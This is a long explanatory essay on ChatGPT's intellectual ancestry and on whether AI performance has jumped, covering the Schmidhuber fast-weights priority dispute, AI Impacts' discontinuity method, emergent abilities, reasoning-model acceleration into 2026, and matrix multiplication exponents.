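ChatGPT is easier to trace than the Yang–Mills proof because the people who developed its parts published most of their work and cited one another. A tracer still has to decide first what to include and how to divide it. One reasonable choice is to include everything in ChatGPT at launch, not only what OpenAI added to GPT-3, and to use six parts: next-word prediction, backpropagation, the transformer, scale, training on human preferences, and a free chat window.

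Someone tracing ChatGPT's sources can record two origins for each part instead of using a single cut-off. The first is the earliest documented statement of the idea, and the second is the work that ChatGPT's builders, or the researchers they drew on, took it from. A part first "worked at scale" when a system that used it and was trained on a lot of data either beat its leading rivals or did the job that ChatGPT needs the part to do.

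Three tests help decide whether an earlier work is really an ancestor:

1. Was it earlier?
2. Did somebody pass it on? Citations, shared researchers and reused code all count as evidence.
3. Would the later system have been different without it?

Nearly every work claimed as an ancestor of ChatGPT came before it, so coming first is weak evidence of influence. It is hardest to tell whether a work made a difference, because nobody can rerun history without it. The best evidence is what problem the builders said they were solving, what happened when they removed a component, and whether they could have found the same idea elsewhere.

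### Predicting the next word

*A History of Large Language Models* (Gundersen, 2025) starts with the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who published a statistical analysis of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913. Markov assumed that each item in a sequence depends only on the few items before it. He was counting vowels and consonants, so Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on communication is a better candidate for the earliest statement of this idea about words. Shannon generated strings of English in which each word depended on the one before. He described such sequences as Markov processes, so the link between his work and Markov's is secure.

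Later researchers estimated the next word by counting how often it had followed the previous one or two words. These models, called n-gram models, never had enough data. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word sequences, and most of them never appear in any collection of text.

In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues got round this by training a neural network to predict the next word. The network represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. If its training text included a sentence about a cat walking on the pavement, it could give a sensible probability to the same sentence about a dog.

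Gundersen sees no conceptual difference between this model and today's largest ones. But it was slow to train, and n-grams were still the usual choice around 2010. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject.

Bengio's 2003 neural language model clearly influenced later work. He co-wrote the 2014 paper that introduced attention to machine translation, and that paper cites the model. It may not have been indispensable, because other researchers had been trying neural language models since 1989.

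### Backpropagation

Backpropagation works out how much each weight in a network contributed to the error. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3. An input of 1 produces 6, but the right answer is 5. If the error is the square of the difference, it is 1, and it rises at a rate of 2 per unit of output.

The computer works backwards from that rate. The second weight multiplies a 2, so raising it increases the error at a rate of 2 × 2 = 4. The first weight's effect on the output is multiplied by 3, so its rate is 2 × 3 = 6. If the computer lowers each weight by a hundredth of its rate, they become 1.94 and 2.96, and the output falls to 5.74. The method is practical for billions of weights because each layer reuses the rates calculated for the layer after it.

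Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the general method behind backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis on how rounding errors build up in a calculation. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized its use in neural networks in 1986. In 2012, a network trained with backpropagation on a large collection of data won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

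Linnainmaa described backpropagation before Rumelhart's group did, but nobody seems to have shown that they learned it from him. Paul Werbos had also proposed using it for neural networks by then, so it would probably have spread without the 1986 paper, perhaps a few years later. From 1986 onwards, people as well as papers link this work to ChatGPT. Hinton co-wrote the 1986 paper, and his student Ilya Sutskever helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-1 paper.

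### Attention and the transformer

In the early 2010s researchers began to build translation systems from two neural networks. One compressed a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the other wrote the translation from that list. Both were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and update a running summary. They had trouble with long sentences because so much had to fit into the list.

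In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio kept a separate list of numbers for every word of the original sentence. Before writing each new word, their system gave every original word a share of its attention, with the shares adding up to 1, and used them to take a weighted average of the lists. It learned how to set these shares in training.

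They measured the result in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human translator's. Attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75 when they trained both systems on sentences of up to 50 words. An established system that used no neural network still scored 33.30.

Bahdanau and colleagues name one similar approach, published a year earlier by Alex Graves. His network generated handwriting from typed text and learned which letter to draw next. It could only move forwards through the text, which is a severe limitation in translation because languages order their words differently.

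Recurrent networks had another drawback. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once is idle much of the time. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent network and kept the attention. Their design, the transformer, compares all the words in a passage with one another at the same time. It scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best, after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

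This history is well documented. Vaswani and colleagues cite the 2014 paper as a source of attention and credit Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks. Uszkoreit had co-written a 2016 paper that used attention without a recurrent network, which the team cites as one of the few exceptions to the usual practice of combining the two.

The team also changed individual components. With one set of attention shares per layer instead of eight, the smaller version of the transformer lost 0.9 BLEU points. Replacing the formula for marking word order with markers learned in training made almost no difference, so tracing the origins of that formula would explain little about why the transformer worked.

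### Scale

OpenAI combined the transformer with next-word prediction in GPT-1, released in June 2018. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". Pre-training means teaching a network to predict text in general before adapting it to a particular task. The design changed little in the next two versions, but the number of weights grew from 117 million in GPT-1 to 1.5 billion in GPT-2 in 2019 and 175 billion in GPT-3 in May 2020, about 1,500 times as many as in GPT-1.

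Popular timelines can contain errors even in this short sequence. Turner says that OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about 8 million web pages as well as books, but the web pages were training data for GPT-2, not GPT-1.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models. They measured a model's average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next word, and found that it fell smoothly as models grew. With enough data and computing power, ten times as many weights multiplied the loss by 10 to the power of −0.076, or about 0.84. This rule gave OpenAI a reason to pay for a much larger model before anyone had built one.

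Researchers at Bell Labs had fitted similar curves in 1993 to predict how much a classifier would improve with more examples. A team at the Chinese company Baidu found smooth scaling in neural networks in 2017. Kaplan's group cited the Baidu paper as the most similar earlier work, so they knew of it. It is less clear that the paper changed what they did, because they ran their own experiments and OpenAI was already building larger models.

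### Human preferences and the chat window

A model that predicts text well does not necessarily answer questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with more quiz questions. To correct this, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to score answers in line with their choices. In the usual formula, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

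A French group, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, published a way of training robots from human preferences in 2011. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind cited that line of work and used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI then applied the method to language, and in 2022 used it on a large general-purpose model to make InstructGPT. Two of the 2017 researchers, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, also worked on InstructGPT, and Leike later helped build ChatGPT.

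This part clearly made a difference. Human judges preferred the answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

Alan Turing imagined a typed conversation with a machine in 1950, and Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist in 1966. In 2001 a scripted program called SmarterChild chatted with millions of people on instant messaging services. But typing messages was so ordinary by 2022 that it makes little sense to look for a single program that gave OpenAI the idea for ChatGPT.

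### The dates together

| Part | Earliest statement | Where it was taken from | First worked at scale | Years from earliest statement | Years from direct source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 1948, Shannon | 2003, Bengio's neural model | 2019, GPT-2 | 71 | 16 |
| Backpropagation | 1970, Linnainmaa | 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | 2012, ImageNet winner | 42 | 26 |
| Attention and the transformer | 2013, Graves (1991 according to Schmidhuber) | 2014, attention in translation | 2017, the transformer | 4 (or 26) | 3 |
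| Scale | 1993, Bell Labs | January 2020, OpenAI's scaling laws | May 2020, GPT-3 | 27 | Under 1 |
| Human preferences | 2011, Akrour and others | 2017, the backflip study | 2022, InstructGPT | 11 | 5 |
| Free chat window | 1950, Turing | No single source | 2022, ChatGPT | 72 | – |

Two of the six parts took about seventy years, counting from the earliest statement of the idea. Counting from their direct sources, none of the six took longer than 26 years, and three took five years or less.

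All six parts existed in some form by the middle of 2020, alongside many methods that ChatGPT did not use.

### Was the transformer invented in 1991?

The most disputed date in the table is Jürgen Schmidhuber's. His research group in Munich worked on recurrent networks in the early 1990s, and in his June 2026 essay *Munich 1991: the Roots of the Current AI Boom*, he argues that the group described a first kind of transformer 26 years before Google did.

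In December 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy remarked, as quoted by Turing Post, that the 2017 paper gets far more notice than the 2014 paper that "actually introduced" attention. Schmidhuber replied that his own work from the early 1990s came first, as he has argued for years.

Schmidhuber described a pair of networks in a report dated 26 March 1991 and published the idea the next year in the journal article *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*. An ordinary network's weights stop changing once training ends. In his system, a slow network learned to change the weights of a fast one as each input arrived, so the fast weights acted as a short-term memory.

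One experiment tested whether the system could remember something across a gap of unknown length. cybertronai's *fast-weights-unknown-delay* re-creates it with four-bit patterns. The network sees a pattern with a signal to store it, waits through a gap of varying length, and must reproduce the pattern when signaled to recall it.

#### The resemblance

A transformer turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a word, it scores each word so far by multiplying that word's key by the current word's query, number by number, and adding up the results. A function called softmax converts the scores into shares by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

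Suppose three words are in memory, the current query is (20, 0), and for simplicity each value is a single number.

| Word in memory | Key | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 10 | 20 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 20 | 0 |
| Third | (0.8, 0.6) | 30 | 16 |

Without softmax, the output is the sum of each score times its value: 20 × 10 + 0 × 20 + 16 × 30 = 680.

A fast-weight system gets the same number without storing the three words. Its weights start at zero, and as each word arrives, the system adds that word's key multiplied by its value to the weights. The weights become (10, 0), then (10, 20), then (34, 38). Applying the query gives 34 × 20 + 38 × 0 = 680.

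The two methods always give the same result because they do the same multiplications in a different order. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) proved this for attention without softmax. It also showed that a family of faster transformers proposed around 2020 works this way, apart from a division that keeps the totals under control. Small differences remain. For example, the 1991 system applied the fast weights to the input itself, while a transformer first turns the input into a query.

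#### The difference

The 2017 transformer and the GPT models do use softmax. In the example, softmax gives the first word 98.2% of the attention, the third 1.8% and the second almost none, so the output is about 10.4, close to the value of the best match. If the system without softmax divides its result by the sum of the scores, it gets 680/36, or about 18.9, a blend of the first and third values.

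The gap matters more as the memory fills up. Schlag and colleagues point out that a fast-weight memory can hold only as many associations as its keys have entries before the associations start to interfere. A standard transformer avoids this by keeping every key and value, so it needs more memory as the text gets longer.

Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, explain that softmax makes this growing memory useful because it can pick out one item sharply from many. Without softmax, a transformer with unlimited memory is no more powerful than a fast-weight system with a fixed amount. They also report that the basic linear version performs far worse in practice, although newer versions have narrowed the gap. Irie has long collaborated with Schmidhuber and has good reason to stress the resemblance, which makes this concession more persuasive.

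#### Applying the tests

Schmidhuber's fast weights came earlier, but the 2014 and 2017 papers cite none of his work on them, though both cite other work from his group. Bahdanau and colleagues wanted a network that didn't have to squeeze a long sentence into one list of numbers, and Vaswani and colleagues wanted to avoid computing one word at a time. Neither goal required the 1991 report, so the transformer would probably have been much the same without it.

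Fast weights could still have reached the transformer team by a route that isn't in the reference lists. Graves, whose handwriting network Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge, had been Schmidhuber's doctoral student. In October 2016, Jimmy Ba, Hinton and others published a paper connecting fast weights to attention, and the transformer team cited a different paper by Ba and Hinton from the same year. These are good leads, but Uszkoreit's paper on attention without a recurrent network had already come out in June, four months before the paper on fast weights and attention. Emails or interviews with the people involved could change this conclusion.

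Other work by Schmidhuber's group does have a documented place in ChatGPT's ancestry. His student Sepp Hochreiter showed in a June 1991 thesis why recurrent networks struggle to learn from distant inputs. The error signal shrinks as it travels backwards, and if each step halves it, less than a millionth is left after 20 steps. In 1997 the two men published a remedy, the long short-term memory (LSTM), which is a recurrent network with a protected memory.

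| Work from the Munich group | Was it passed on? | Would the transformer have been different without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast weights, March 1991 | No evidence in the papers of 2014 and 2017 | Probably not |
| Pre-training a network to predict its next input, April 1991 | No documented chain to GPT-1 is known | Probably not |
| Hochreiter's thesis, June 1991 | Yes. The 2014 paper cites it | Probably not much, since Bengio and others described the same problem in 1994 |
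| LSTM, 1997 | Yes. The papers of 2014 and 2017 cite it | Possibly. It helped make translation by neural networks work, and so created the systems that the transformer improved on |
| Highway networks, May 2015 | Indirectly. The transformer uses shortcuts between layers from a December 2015 design whose makers cited highway networks | Unclear, because those makers described the work as concurrent with their own |

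The best-documented links are therefore not the ones Schmidhuber argues for most strongly.

#### Priority and ancestry

akmaier replied to the essay in *Five Months in Munich*, which was written with some help from AI. akmaier accepts that linear attention already existed in the early 1990s and thinks the usual citations hide how old the mathematics is. But akmaier credits the 2017 team with finding a combination of softmax attention, word-order markers, training methods and chip-friendly calculations that worked on real text. akmaier also says it is unfair to expect a 1991 report to include large demonstrations, because computing was vastly more expensive then.

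akmaier endorses Schmidhuber's principle that an inventor should get credit for inventing a method, and a populariser only for popularising it. This is a sound rule for giving credit, but it concerns who was first. Ancestry depends on whether the later builders got the idea from that person, directly or indirectly. Schmidhuber has a strong claim to have been first with the linear form of attention. He has not shown that the transformer descends from it.

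Tracing ancestry by mathematical resemblance alone would also extend the family tree much too far. Irie and Gershman point out that the step linking fast weights to attention is the same one Mark Aizerman and colleagues used in 1964 to relate the perceptron to another kind of learning method. They add that simple neural networks are equivalent to linear regression, which dates from about 1805. Schlag and colleagues have a fair answer to part of this, which is that earlier memories of this kind followed fixed rules for storing patterns, while in Schmidhuber's system a network learned what to store. The 1991 work was therefore an advance on its predecessors, but that doesn't show that anyone at Google used it.

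### What was new in November 2022

The people who built ChatGPT did not think they had made a scientific breakthrough. In MIT Technology Review's 2023 article *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said OpenAI had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". Two of his colleagues pointed to OpenAI's earlier models, Leike in the same article and co-founder John Schulman in an interview published by Patel (2024).

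Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at OpenAI's rival Meta, was blunter. In January 2023 he said that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were "not particularly innovative" and that the program was "well put together", according to *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?* reported that he also said Google, Meta and "half a dozen startups" had very similar models. The Decoder agreed that ChatGPT combined existing methods in a new interface.

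LeCun worked for a competitor, so he had a motive to play ChatGPT down. Carpenter (2023), writing a day after reports that Microsoft would invest another 10 billion dollars in OpenAI, called LeCun's remark only half the story in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'* Even so, the dates above support LeCun's claim about the techniques. Whether anyone could have foreseen the demand is a separate question.

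Three things about ChatGPT were new or nearly new. OpenAI had trained the model specifically for conversation, although it described the method as the one used for InstructGPT with slight changes. It let almost anyone use the model for free. And people found the combination useful for ordinary tasks.

Meta had offered free access to a large chatbot before ChatGPT. In August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3, which also had 175 billion weights, on a public website for Americans. The chatbot got attention mainly for its rude remarks about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. This suggests that the chat window could not have made ChatGPT a success without the training behind it. It is also plausible that the training alone would not have been enough, because InstructGPT had not drawn similar attention.

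### What else might have won

Readers of the 2017 paper had good reason to take several other designs seriously. The table gives each design's BLEU score and the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, in billions of billions.

| System | Design | English to German | Training | English to French | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's GNMT | Recurrent | 24.6 | 23 | 39.92 | 140 |
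| Facebook's ConvS2S | Convolutional | 25.16 | 9.6 | 40.46 | 150 |
| Google's mixture of experts | Recurrent, with specialised sub-networks | 26.03 | 20 | 40.56 | 120 |
| Transformer, small | Attention only | 27.3 | 3.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, large | Attention only | 28.4 | 23 | 41.8 | 23 |

The transformer won clearly on German. On French, the small version scored lower than all three rivals, although it needed far less training, and the large version led by about a point. These figures showed that the transformer was an efficient translation system, but they were little evidence that it would lead to a chatbot.

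Convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring words over many layers, were a strong alternative to transformers. They also process words in parallel, but they need more steps to connect distant words. With the money that later went into transformers, engineers might have reduced this disadvantage.

Recurrent networks had even more support. In early 2018, two of the most successful pre-trained language systems, ELMo and ULMFiT, were LSTMs. Several groups had also designed simplified recurrent networks that could be trained in parallel. Irie and Gershman write that these networks were very similar to Mamba, a recurrent design that became popular in 2023 as a possible competitor to the transformer. So the idea of a fast recurrent network was available in 2017, and it lost out to the transformer for a while before attracting interest again.

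The third alternative used transformers but trained them on a different task. Google's BERT, released in October 2018, learned by filling in missing words, using the text on both sides of the gap. It was soon much more widely used than GPT-1 for tasks such as classifying sentences or finding answers in a passage. If most researchers had stayed with that approach, they would have had excellent tools for analysing text, but models like BERT are poorly suited to writing it.

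A large recurrent or convolutional network could also have learned to predict the next word, and OpenAI could have trained it on human preferences and given it a chat window. It might have been slower or more expensive, but users would have recognised the product. ChatGPT would have changed more if researchers had kept preferring models that fill in gaps in text, because it depends on writing one word after another.

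Vaswani and colleagues, who invented the transformer, did not regard generating output one piece at a time as settled. At the end of their 2017 paper, they listed plans to make generation "less sequential" and to extend the model to images, audio and video.

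## Testing whether performance jumped

A technology can have well-documented ancestors and still far exceed the earlier trend in performance, as the atomic bomb did with explosives. ChatGPT's parts also have well-documented ancestors, so an investigator has to measure the earlier trend to find out whether ChatGPT broke it.

### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, uses a procedure that anyone can repeat:

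1. Choose a metric and collect its earlier records, with dates.
2. Decide what shape the earlier progress had, such as a straight line or an exponential curve.
3. Work out how many years the earlier rate would have needed to reach the new record.
4. Subtract the years that actually passed since the last record.

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

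AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it is worth more than 100. It calls a discontinuity robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation, which is a matter of judgement.

Identifying a trend break, a lasting change in the rate of progress, also requires records from after the event. Jumps and trend breaks often occur together. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and for decades the highest known such temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a ceramic called YBa2Cu3O7 passed 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend, and the rate afterwards was 5.7 kelvin a year. The printing press, by contrast, produced no robust jump in the number of books, but the time that number took to double fell from 104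 years to 43.

### Three million years or 5,600

The shape in step 2 can matter more than any of the data. In Grace's figures, for example, explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the strength of TNT in roughly a thousand years, and then to about 4,500 times with the first nuclear weapons.

If the earlier growth was linear, strength rose by 1.5 units in 1,000 years, or 0.0015 a year. At that rate, the jump from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 3 million years. If the growth was exponential, strength doubled every 500 years, since it had quadrupled in 1,000. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes 11.1 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years.

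AI Impacts also assumed exponential progress for its estimate of about 7,000 years, but its own list of explosives implies a doubling about every 630 years. Without gunpowder, the earliest explosive on the list, the group's estimate is still more than 3,000 years. The estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, but all are far above 100 years, so the conclusion that the bomb was a large discontinuity is safe, even though the 7,000-year figure is best treated as a sign of an enormous jump and not as a precise measurement.

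The result does depend on the shape of the trend for the SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Nobody has a full record of ship sizes, so AI Impacts used Royal Navy warships as a stand-in. On its usual assumptions, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But warships had been growing at an increasing rate, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

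Whether performance jumped also depends on the metric. AI Impacts estimates that an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 money, excluding development, compared with about $10,500 per ton for TNT itself in 1920. The bomb was no improvement in cost per unit of explosive power. The comparison is rough because the TNT price covers only the explosive, while the bomb's covers the whole weapon.

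The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in how fast a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts applied the procedure to 38 trends (Grace also gives the number as 37) and found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities.

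| Event | Trend | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
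| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these jumps happened because a steady improvement had to pass a threshold before it counted. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners six years later, so it would have been about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic. It couldn't fly that far, and aeroplanes kept getting faster until one made the crossing in 1919, at about four times the speed of the best liner. The record for crossing speed therefore showed sixteen years of ordinary progress as a single jump.

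Grace points out that such a jump can be predictable. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must reach a certain speed to cross an ocean, so anyone following rocket speeds before 1957 could have seen that the first missile to cross one would be far faster than any aeroplane.

Other causes are harder to predict. Nuclear weapons used a store of energy that nobody had used before. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* adds that the United States tried to build them almost as soon as it knew they were feasible, so they were probably worth building before anyone discovered how. No government had therefore spent decades making weaker versions that would have made progress more gradual. The Paris Gun fired shells to an altitude of 25 miles, when the previous record Grace knows of was about one, and its purpose was mostly to frighten Parisians. Such a gun may have been possible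 for years without being worth the money.

These cases are weak evidence of how common jumps are. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one, so the 32% that had a large, robust discontinuity is at best an upper limit on the rate for technology in general. Grace describes much of the data as somewhat unreliable and would not be surprised if a closer check changed one or two of the ten.

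Jumps were also concentrated in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most and usually find many small ones. If so, a jump in a secondary measure is weak evidence of a jump in overall usefulness.

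### AlexNet

AlexNet is the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and, in many popular histories, began modern AI. Grace reports that it was only a few years ahead of the trend, which can be checked from the contest results. The winning programs got 28.2% of pictures wrong in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points a year. AlexNet got 15.3% wrong, a further improvement of 10.5 points. At the earlier rate that would have taken 4.4 years, but it took one, so AlexNet was 3.4 years ahead.

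If the error rate is assumed to shrink by the same percentage each year, AlexNet was 4.9 years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts tried three versions of the measure, and none gave a discontinuity of more than ten years.

The weakness is that the trend is based on only two contests. If the 2010 winner's error rate had been 27% instead of 28.2%, the earlier rate of progress would have been half as fast, and AlexNet would have been nearly eight years ahead of the trend. Nobody has shown a large discontinuity, but two data points can't rule one out.

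The stronger case for AlexNet's importance is that error rates fell faster after it. The winners' error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. From 2012 to 2015 it shrank by about 38% a year, compared with about 9% between 2010 and 2011. The change is much smaller when measured in percentage points, from 2.4 a year to 3.9, partly because an error rate can't go below zero.

### The argument over emergent abilities

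AI researchers have also disagreed about whether abilities jump as models grow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, called an ability "emergent" if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their many examples, smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly do short sums, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion weights. They argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending the results of smaller models.

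The following year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy on one symbol raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each symbol | Chance that all ten are right |
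|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The left-hand column improves steadily, while the right-hand one stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. Schaeffer's group found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its improvement looked smooth.

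Wei's group had already noticed that smaller models were improving on a finer measure while their all-or-nothing scores stayed flat. Their argument still has merit, because a person who asks for a sum wants the whole answer to be right. The same models can show gradual progress on one measure and a jump on the other. Partial credit is better for forecasting because it shows progress earlier, but all-or-nothing marking is often closer to what users notice.

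In 2025 David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued from complexity science that researchers should call an ability emergent only if there is evidence of a new and simpler organisation inside the network, not just a jump in a score. A survey by Leonardo Berti and colleagues the same year extended the discussion to reasoning models, which improve through extra training and longer computation as well as greater size.

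The original dispute was about how performance changes with model size, not over time. A sharp rise with size becomes a sudden jump over time only if companies go from a model below the critical size to one above it in a single step. OpenAI did roughly that in 2020 with GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress changed around that time.

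The researchers used four metrics. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. METR's time horizon is used here to mean the length of task that a model completes half the time. The other two were an index of mathematics tests and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

They then fitted eight curves to each. One was a straight line, one was a line that could bend once, and one was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five bent upwards in different ways, the most extreme reaching infinity at a definite date. A flexible curve will always fit old data well, so they judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. They fitted each one to the early results only, checked its forecasts for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated this.

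Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the pair of separate lines predicted best. In that fit, reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upward also did well on individual metrics, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for any exact rate.

WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to reveal a modest break. The three metrics that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. The finding may therefore not apply to other kinds of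 work.

In a later analysis with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the index's growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The jump can be measured as the gap between its two fitted lines in mid-September 2024, when the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. That gap of 4.7 points equals roughly nine months of growth at the earlier rate. This is tiny by AI Impacts' standards, and the steeper slope has mattered far more.

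The cause is less certain than the acceleration. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for the single date when the index sped up and found April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. For METR's time horizons, it found October 2024. Several things changed over those months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power used for each answer.

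### The results of November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index when it was released on 9 November 2026, up from the previous best of 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Extending the September line to the release date gives about 167.9, with a 90% range for the next record model of about 164.4 to 173.9. The score is therefore at the very top of the range and about five months ahead of the line. Epoch AI reported on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, which makes it less likely that the score was a fluke in one model's testing.

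This isn't yet evidence of another trend break. On 1 September the best score was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, more than two points below the line. Records arrive in steps, so a line through them will be too high just before a step and too low just after. It would take several more months of scores above the line to show a break. Compared with the older line for models without reasoning, however, Claude Fable 5.2 is more than four years ahead.

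METR's results agree with this. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November, it reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with its estimate of seven months in March 2025. The best model's horizon was about an hour then, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. That growth is 4.75 doublings, which would have taken 33 months at the older rate but took 20. The comparison is approximate because METR measured the 27 hours on new and harder tasks, but it would have to have overstated the newest models' horizons nearly fourfold for there to have been no acceleration.

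### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, including inside neural networks. The school method for two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting a large table into four blocks and applying his method repeatedly reduces the work to about n^2.81, where 2.81 is roughly the base-2 logarithm of 7. Researchers have kept lowering this power, which they call the exponent.

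| Year | Best known exponent |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 |
| 1979 | 2.780 |
| 1981 | 2.496 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 |
| 2012 | 2.37288 |
| 2020 | 2.37286 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 |

An OpenAI system produced the last entry, which cut the exponent by 0.121. The number of years of progress this represents depends almost entirely on which part of the table is used to calculate the earlier rate.

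| Period used for the earlier rate | Average fall per year | Years needed for the October cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 to 1990 | 0.037 | 3 |
| 1969 to 2024 | 0.0079 | 15 |
| 1990 to 2024 | 0.00012 | About 1,000 |
| 2012 to 2020 | 0.0000025 | About 50,000 |

The result can look ordinary or miraculous depending on whether it is compared with the period from 1969 or with the 2010s. The history of the methods gives a reason to choose between these periods. In *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication*, Alman, Duan and colleagues (2024) explain that all the best results of the previous 38 years had used one technique, the laser method, which cannot lower the exponent below 2.3078 from its usual starting point. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2020) shows how hard progress had become, lowering the exponent only from 2.37287 to 2.37286.

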